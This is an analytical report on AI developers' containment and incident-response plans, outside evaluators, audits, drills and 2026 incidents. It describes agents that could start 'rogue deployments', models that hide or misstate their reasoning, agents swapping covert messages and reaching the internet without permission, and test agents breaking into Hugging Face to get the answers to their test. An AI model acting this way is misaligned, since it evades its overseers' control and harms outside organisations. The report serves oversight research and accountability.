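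The scorecards would be more useful if publishing a plan became normal. By the same calculation, if 95% of well-prepared developers published one, a developer that didn't would have only about an 8% chance of being well prepared, so a zero would be a serious warning. A zero is a weak warning at present because companies have had no settled standard for what to publish, and some have legitimate reasons not to.

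A company's silence about incidents is hard to interpret for the same reason. In its reporting on the intrusion by OpenAI's models, the public broadcaster KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers hadn't disclosed similar events, but that this didn't mean none had happened. A company that looks carefully for incidents and reports them can appear less safe than one that doesn't look.

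Scoring can also change the plans themselves, because once companies know what earns points, the easiest way to improve their scores is to write the missing paragraphs. In December the Future of Life Institute said that Meta's new safety framework might support better disclosures, and that the Chinese developer Z.ai was working on a plan for existential risk. Both developments are welcome, but each would probably raise the company's grade well before anyone could tell whether it had become better at handling an emergency.

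Writing a plan down is still useful, because it forces a company to decide who can shut a model down and gives employees a document to point to when a manager hesitates. A specific plan also lets outsiders compare the company's response to an incident with what it promised. If the company said staff would cut off an agent within ten minutes and they take two hours, outsiders can see that it missed its target. Without a published plan, the company could claim that it had intended almost any response.

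### Reasons for keeping a plan secret

Developers have security reasons to keep their plans secret beyond hiding alarms from thieves. A plan might name the few people who can order a shutdown, which would make them targets for bribery or impersonation. It might also list the systems the company would disconnect first or the backup it would use, and an attacker could prepare for both. Unlike banks and hospitals, AI developers also risk having a published plan end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to contain, because models learn from text on the internet.

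Most of this justifies leaving out details, such as names, but not withholding the whole plan. A company can also try to keep the plan out of its own training data, though it can't control what other developers train on. Even an unpublished plan may reach a model, since an agent working inside the company may have access to internal documents.

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Parts of a containment plan can meet that standard, such as Control Room's fail-closed design, since knowing about it doesn't help anyone keep a job running. A hidden tripwire can't meet it because it is useful only while it stays hidden, and companies should be able to keep a few of those. But a company needs a better plan if its whole plan would fail once a model or an intruder had read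 it.

Companies may also worry about being sued. A court, a regulator or a customer can hold a company to its published plan. If the plan promises to cut off a misbehaving agent within ten minutes and the company takes an hour, the plan could become evidence of negligence. Even a list of possible disasters could be used to show that the company had foreseen the harm. Lawyers would probably prefer a promise to take "appropriate measures", which is very hard to break. Their advice may therefore contribute to the vagueness that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes.

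Keeping a plan secret protects a company from lawsuits less than it seems to, though it is reasonable to worry about being sued over a published one. A court can often order a company to hand over internal documents, and a detailed private plan that nobody followed would look at least as bad as a public one. Having no plan would look even worse if competitors had them. A company can also limit its exposure by promising only what it has practised. If its drills take between 20 and 40 minutes, it can publish a target of an hour. Fear of lawsuits better explains why a company would make cautious promises than why it would make none. For the public, being able to hold a company to its plan is one of the main reasons to want it published.

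Companies also have self-interested reasons not to publish detailed plans. A detailed plan could show competitors how a company uses its own models, alarm customers and investors by describing how those models might act against the company, or reveal that the company hasn't done much to prepare. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart from real security concerns, because any of them could lead a company to leave out the same details.

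Digital Matters argues that AI developers are held to a lower standard than ordinary hosting and payment companies, whose rules on incident response set fixed deadlines and require annual testing. It cites the EU's data protection law, the security standard for payment cards, and SOC 2, an audit that many business software companies undergo. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't quite support publishing everything, because these rules generally don't require companies to make their emergency plans public. In a SOC 2 audit, for instance, an accountant examines the company's controls and writes a report, which customers usually read under a confidentiality agreement.

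AI developers could similarly publish a version of their plan that covers the roles, severity levels, time limits and conditions for restarting. An outside assessor would read the full version, check that the people named in it know their jobs, and publish a short statement with the date and result of the last test. Tripwires and names would stay private.

Such a statement would be better evidence than a higher score on any of the three scorecards, as long as the company didn't choose an assessor who was sure to be friendly. A company that says it has good measures it can't publish may be telling the truth, but if it won't show them to a trusted assessor either, security is no longer much of a reason for keeping them secret.

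## Evidence from evaluators and employees inside the companies

Someone with access to a company's private records can check whether its public statements match what it believes. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

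Anthropic's policy put its threshold for automated AI research at roughly a factor of two. Readers of the public version would therefore have thought Anthropic was more clearly below the threshold than Anthropic itself thought. METR could compare the public and non-public versions because Anthropic let it read both.

Several outside groups have had this kind of access since early 2026, though the companies still decide much of what these groups may see and publish. Employees see more, but they may risk their jobs by talking about it.

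### METR's study of four companies

In February 2026 METR began a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Each also shared unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and published research. It also used a separate exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security, and found several.

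METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents from February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

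Staff should be able to remove a small, fragile group of agents once they find it, which is fairly good news for containment. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the reassuring half of its conclusion was already becoming outdated when METR published it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

None of the four companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but didn't ask for their approval. But each company could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about itself, and METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

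A company could also have left the study without any announcement at any time before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies besides the four that finished had started. A company with poor controls has the strongest reason to leave, so the four may have better controls than the industry as a whole.

METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the study and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to argue about. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the study offers little help to someone trying to find out which of the four companies has the best plan.

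### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's later work at Anthropic focused more deeply on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

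METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day, November 5. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the August report had understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been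 more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later, but outsiders can't tell how much METR's criticism influenced the decision.

METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic in its May review of the February risk report, finding that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. Two critical reviews in six months are some evidence that METR's need for good relations with Anthropic hasn't stopped it from criticising the company.

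Readers can check much less of the November work than METR's experts could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

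METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Relying on METR's judgment is therefore riskier for readers than if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, because other experts might have read the same material differently and outsiders cannot check whether they would.

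On November 27, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In the chair's reply the same day, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argues that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but that it doesn't rule out sharing the material with a committee in confidence. The letter asks for a confidential copy by December 11.

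Byrne's argument is sound but incomplete. A second confidential reader would make the finding less dependent on one organisation's judgement, though the committee would need expert help to interpret the data.

### The terms of access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month.

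Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR this access. The announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked that summer. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, sets out the terms for METR's team of six.

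OpenAI named its evaluators a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached a separate agreement with each of four organisations:

- Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
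- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It gives its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

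| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, narrower subject for each assessor |
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and systems; Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees on an approved list |
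| Veto over publication | None | None over Transluce's report as a whole, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | For Transluce, intellectual property and other non-public information; for Apollo Research, confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
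| Discussing redactions | METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified | Transluce and Apollo Research may explain how they affected the conclusions |

As written, Anthropic's terms are clearly better for discovering something the company didn't expect, because an evaluator who can talk to anyone may learn about a problem that wasn't on the agenda. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four has access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

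OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

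Another restriction is that Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team on duty once ignored an alarm for an hour. If no record of the delay survives and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo Research could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions.

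The restriction on Transluce may be more serious. The public will see Transluce's results only for released models, but unreleased models caused some of the worst incidents of 2026, including the hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI has agreed that the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. That gives directors better information, but it doesn't help outsiders judge the models most likely to cause an emergency.

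OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's September principles included time to fix problems before the findings came out. Security researchers routinely allow this because publishing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. But the delay needs a fixed limit, or the public may read about a system that the company has already replaced.

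Anthropic's terms look better than its practice in November. METR wrote in its two reports that month that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. METR had started the work in August, so the older rule may have carried over. The next report will be a better test of whether the new categories are narrow in practice. They aren't if METR again has to leave out most of its best evidence.

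Gyges doubts that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic under any such terms. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

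METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees. It took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, and in August it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. It still needs the company's permission, however. The ban on vetoes protects a report that METR has already written, but Anthropic could decide not to invite METR back.

Companies have a fair reason to limit evaluators' access, because each evaluator gives attackers another way to reach company secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached.

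### How much assurance an audit can give

Even an honest and capable evaluator may have to accept much of what the company says without verifying it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much an audit depends on such trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation.

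| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The least assurance, with the most reliance on the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | More assurance than level 2 | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |
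| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

As an example of how the levels would apply to a contingency plan, suppose a company claims it can stop any agent within ten minutes. An auditor with little access might read a summary of the last drill and check that it supports the claim. With more access, the auditor could interview the participants and read the original logs. To reach the highest level, the auditor would also need to rule out that the company had edited the logs or held the drill on an unusually easy system.

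Brundage and colleagues don't rate the arrangements that came later in the year. METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems closest to level 2, since its staff can use internal tools and question employees without relying on prepared summaries. OpenAI's pilots give assessors plenty of private information but limit each one to a single subject, so they fall short of the broad assessment level 2 requires. Nobody has come near level 4, so outsiders have to assume that the companies aren't deliberately misleading their evaluators.

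Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and software. This is essential for emergency planning because testing a model would not reveal that the person on duty doesn't know they are allowed to stop it.

Audit findings can also become outdated and misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically if an assumption stops being true. They also recommend fresh reviews after major changes and serious incidents. For example, if a company replaced its monitoring software, an earlier finding about how quickly the company noticed problems would lapse until someone tested the new software.

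Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but the case for auditing doesn't depend on them. Financial auditors have long examined confidential records, and the paper draws on their experience to propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

### What employees have reported

Employees can describe things that a visiting evaluator may miss, such as whether managers welcome bad news. Managers' attitudes directly affect contingency plans, because a plan that relies on worried employees to raise an alarm fails if they are unwilling to do so.

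On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

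Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the communications and the policies. A company is entitled to control how its secrets are shared, even with a trusted evaluator. But if Korbak's account is right, employees have reason to be wary of the outsiders OpenAI has since invited in. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, since colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke may decide to say nothing. One advantage of the approved list is that the people on it know they are allowed to talk.

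*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson's testimony is worth more than most because he would have known how the safety reports compared with what staff said in private. But "broken" is a judgement about the whole company and doesn't identify a procedure that failed.

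The broadest testimony comes from anonymous sources in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. The article, published on November 24, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said that recent advances had made models difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

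An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither spokesperson disputed that the models are hard to contain.

More than two dozen people are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled employees, but they are a small share of the staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. They may also have heard some of the same stories from each other. The article gives good reason to think concern about containment is widespread inside both companies. It doesn't describe what happened in any of the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model got past one barrier but still faced another, or whether staff had trouble stopping it at all.

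### Whether anyone examined the emergency response

Most of this evidence concerns how dangerous the models are and whether the companies would notice them misbehaving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the study of four companies as covering the capabilities, alignment and monitoring of the most advanced models. Its finding on rogue deployments is relevant to containment, but it is a judgement about what agents could do against a company's defences and doesn't estimate how long staff would need to shut the agents down. The November assessment of Anthropic was about the pace of research.

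The work on monitoring comes closest to testing a contingency plan, because it tests detection, the first step of any response. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks of testing. This apparently led to improvements, and OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models. But effective monitoring doesn't guarantee that someone will respond to an alert or have permission to act.

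The subjects that OpenAI has agreed with its four assessors do not include the decision to stop a model, the halt itself or the conditions for restarting. Transluce comes closest to covering the conditions for restarting, because it will see documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which the company wants in place before it continues frontier training. But Transluce was assigned to judge the tests for misbehaviour.

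METR's team at Anthropic can publish its own assessments of the company's incidents and practices, so its remit is wide enough to investigate a recent incident. It could use the internal records to work out when the first warning appeared, when a person understood it, who decided to act and when the agent stopped. In July, METR wrote about the questions an outside investigation of an AI incident should answer and the access it might require. The team could also ask whoever is on duty on a Sunday night which models they may shut down without calling anyone, and compare the answer with the written plan.

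## Rehearsals and simulated crises

An evaluator can ask the person on duty which models they may shut down, but the answer shows only what that person believes. A rehearsal can show whether colleagues agree and, if it uses real systems, whether the shutdown works. Governments and research groups have published several simulated AI crises, mostly with players acting as government officials. Developers have published very little about their own rehearsals.

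### Talking through a crisis and acting it out

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads a discussion and nobody deploys any equipment, according to *What is a cyber exercise*, a guide from JAMK, a Finnish university.

A facilitator might announce that at two on a Sunday morning a monitor flagged an agent sending files to an unknown server. The engineer on duty would call the head of security, who would want the chief executive's approval, but the chief executive is on a plane. The company has found a gap in its plan just by holding a meeting. The same discussion might reveal that two people both think they are in charge, or that nobody has the cloud provider's emergency number.

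But if the engineer answers that they would revoke the agent's permissions, the facilitator has to take their word that this would work. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes operations-based exercises, in which people actually react to the scenario, for instance by mobilising staff. One kind is a drill, which usually checks a single function in a single organisation. In a live drill, the engineer would issue the command against a running job and might discover that their login had expired or that part of the job was still running on another machine.

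A developer can safely practice stopping an AI system by using an inexpensive research job or a harmless program that stands in for a misbehaving agent. A successful drill is good evidence that staff can stop a system that isn't resisting, but much weaker evidence that they can stop one that is.

### Planning for the "day after"

Curi's Axios article of October 9, 2026, on executives' private planning for a public and political revolt, also suggests that the cyberattack they expected might begin with a swarm of agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with someone misusing an already available model. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

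Most of the planning Curi describes is about lawmakers and blame. The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November midterm elections and then quickly try to shut down AI. They worried that an ageing Congress would struggle with the subject, and that slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could damage a fragile economy. Executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Curi expects such a disaster to turn the public further against the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and against President Trump for his reluctance to regulate.

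An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" but that it doesn't treat these as inevitable. That sounds like a tabletop exercise, though OpenAI may also hold live drills. Anthropic declined to comment, which doesn't show whether it holds exercises, but it promised in writing in 2025 to hold them.

The article doesn't show what technical drills any of the companies run. Executives who discuss Congress with a reporter may not be the people who practise stopping AI agents, and a company would have less reason to leak a routine shutdown test than a plan for surviving a revolt.

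### Exercises with published designs

RAND has published the design and findings of a 2025 exercise about a loss of control, which it called the Robot Insurgency scenario. It ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, with 11 to 14 people each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis.

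In the first turn, someone had attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were autonomous AI agents, which were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had started taking over factories.

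The players needed to identify the attacker because many of their options were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Some steps made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences for critical infrastructure.

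In all four runs, players doubted that the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown of the affected systems. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with the companies that owned them. They wanted a detailed response plan, but thought the United States hadn't done the thinking or built the capabilities for one. Many pointed out that most AI talent is in private companies, so officials might need a developer's help to analyse a rogue model. A developer's plan should therefore specify who would take the government's call and how staff would quickly find out whether the agents were running on the company's model.

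RAND designed the exercise to find out what information, tools and plans officials would want. It can't show how well a developer would respond, because nobody played a developer and the agents had already escaped by the time the players learned of them. RAND suggests giving future players some of what these groups lacked, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing the runs would help show which preparations change people's decisions.

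The scenario is part of a much larger series. According to Girven, the RAND team had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, and the players included industry leaders. In 2026 RAND published findings from another exercise, on biological risks.

Developers took part in two US government exercises in 2024, but these are now mainly of historical interest. On June 13, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft building in Virginia for a four-hour exercise. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia took part, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense. CISA's list of participants, which it didn't present as complete, doesn't include Anthropic, Google or Meta. Participants worked through how they would share information and coordinate their response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled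 system.

A second exercise later in 2024 tested a draft playbook for this kind of cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims, which included examining how companies respond to a multistage AI incident and finding weaknesses in their plans. CISA made the scenarios available and said it would put the lessons into the playbook. Its announcement and its summary of the series are evidence that OpenAI attended, but they don't report what the participants decided or whose procedures fell short, so readers can't tell from them how well OpenAI did.

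Two other exercises dealt more directly with advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference. A developer would face a similar emergency, but its staff would have the lab's logs. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The report's findings are preliminary, but it urges governments to start preparing immediately for the most challenging scenarios.

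### What a company would have to publish

For a company's rehearsal to count as evidence, outsiders need to know how hard it was and what went wrong.

| Item | What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | What went wrong, when, on which systems, and who took part | Stopping a small job on a spare machine is much easier than stopping a large training run |
| Warning | Whether staff knew the date, or only that a drill would happen at some point | People who expect an alarm notice it sooner |
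| Time to halt | Separate times for noticing the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the system | A fast shutdown can distract from a slow decision |
| Failures | Everything that didn't work, including alarms that nobody answered | A drill without any failures may have been too easy |
| Repairs | What the company changed, and the result of a repeat drill | Finding a fault doesn't fix it |

A useful entry might read like this, with invented details. One night in March, a test program began moving dummy files out of a research cluster. The staff on duty knew there would be a drill that quarter but not when. They took 41 minutes to notice, 18 to decide what to do and one to stop the program. They spent most of the 18 minutes finding someone with permission to act, so the company gave that permission to everyone on the night rota. In a repeat drill in May, the decision took four minutes.

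An outsider could see from this short paragraph that the company had sped up its decisions and should work on detection next. Publishing it would give an attacker little help, especially if the company had already made the repair.

A single successful drill is weak evidence that a plan works. A plan that fails one time in three would still pass one drill two times out of three, but it would pass six similar, independent drills in a row only about 9% of the time. Six successes would therefore be much more convincing, provided the company hadn't left out any failures. To address that concern, it could announce in advance how many drills it will hold and report them all. Better still, an embedded evaluator could choose the night of each drill and check the reported times against the original logs.

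### What developers have reported

OpenAI once planned to hold regular drills. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, recommended them at least once a year to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test how the organisation would respond under the pressures of its business and culture. Testing for those pressures was sensible, since an employee who knows how to stop a profitable product may still hesitate to do it.

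In April 2025 OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among the changes to its Preparedness Framework, as it shifted its attention to continuous red-teaming, in which people attack the company's safeguards to find weaknesses. Continuous testing probably gives better evidence about the safeguards than a yearly drill would. But red-teaming is a poor substitute for drills, because it mostly tests whether safeguards hold, while a drill tests what people do after a safeguard has failed. The governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 doesn't mention drills, but the company has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August and could bring them back.

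The most direct evidence comes from a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that asked companies which parts of an emergency response they had in place. One option was "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months". In July 2025, none of OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (the Chinese developer now called Z.ai) selected it. Zhipu and xAI reported, however, that they had successfully tested returning to an older model and restricting a model's abilities, including for internal deployments.

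When the Future of Life Institute asked companies again for its summer 2026 index, only Z.ai reported a drill. It also reported a written emergency plan with a trigger, a named incident commander, staff on duty around the clock, and 24-hour contacts in government. These answers make Z.ai, which got a D- overall, look better rehearsed than any company ranked above it. But it gave no date, scenario or result for the drill, and the word "simulation" in the question could also cover a tabletop exercise.

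OpenAI answered in its own words both times, describing response leads, on-call staff and the ability to replace a model worldwide with an older version. As proof, it cited its 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model overly flattering. A real rollback is better evidence that the process works than a drill would be. But flattery is a much easier problem than an agent acting against the company, and OpenAI had an older version ready to take over. Anthropic referred the institute to its policies and transparency pages and didn't name a drill. The published survey contains no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

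None of these answers, which the institute collected up to June 3, 2026, included a drill's scenario, how much warning staff had, how long the halt took, what failed or what was repaired. OpenAI's statement to Axios in October didn't either. OpenAI has since published a 35-second limit for halting research jobs, so it could begin by reporting how long its staff take to decide on a halt in an unannounced drill.

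## The incidents of 2026 as tests of the plans

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing repeatedly got into other organisations' systems without permission. The companies and some of their victims have published enough for outsiders to reconstruct much of the response.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI models broke into part of the systems that run Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment it had meant to isolate, and the models went looking for the answers to the test.

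OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes four occasions when its staff noticed signs of trouble, three of them before the intrusion:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages on an internal service and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the messages or why they mattered |
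| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | Staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | An unauthorised user had administrator-level control of the internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity linked to the same service | OpenAI stopped the tests and began a wider investigation |

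The June 27 alert gave OpenAI a good chance to prevent the intrusion two weeks before it began. Detection worked, since the responders traced the alert to the right test and even found that agents were using the internal service as a message board, but the decision about how to respond failed. Stopping a test is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product, so OpenAI could have had a rule to stop any test whose agents were somewhere they shouldn't be, and investigate afterwards.

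OpenAI also failed to tell the leaders responding on July 5 that staff had seen agents exchanging messages in May and June. The leaders fixed the weakness they knew about and restarted the tests, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet. Gruetzemacher's warning about relaxing containment too early applies here, although OpenAI probably thought it had removed the threat.

June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends. That may be a coincidence, but it shows why a plan has to work with whoever is on call.

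Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system, which uses AI to separate real threats from noise, flagged it. Hugging Face removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. When it told the public on July 16, it still did not know whose agents were responsible.

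OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was affected. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done. Willison (2026) notes that this was when OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

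When the alert came on July 19, agents had been getting onto the internet for 11 days. Halting them faster after the alert wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended six days earlier.

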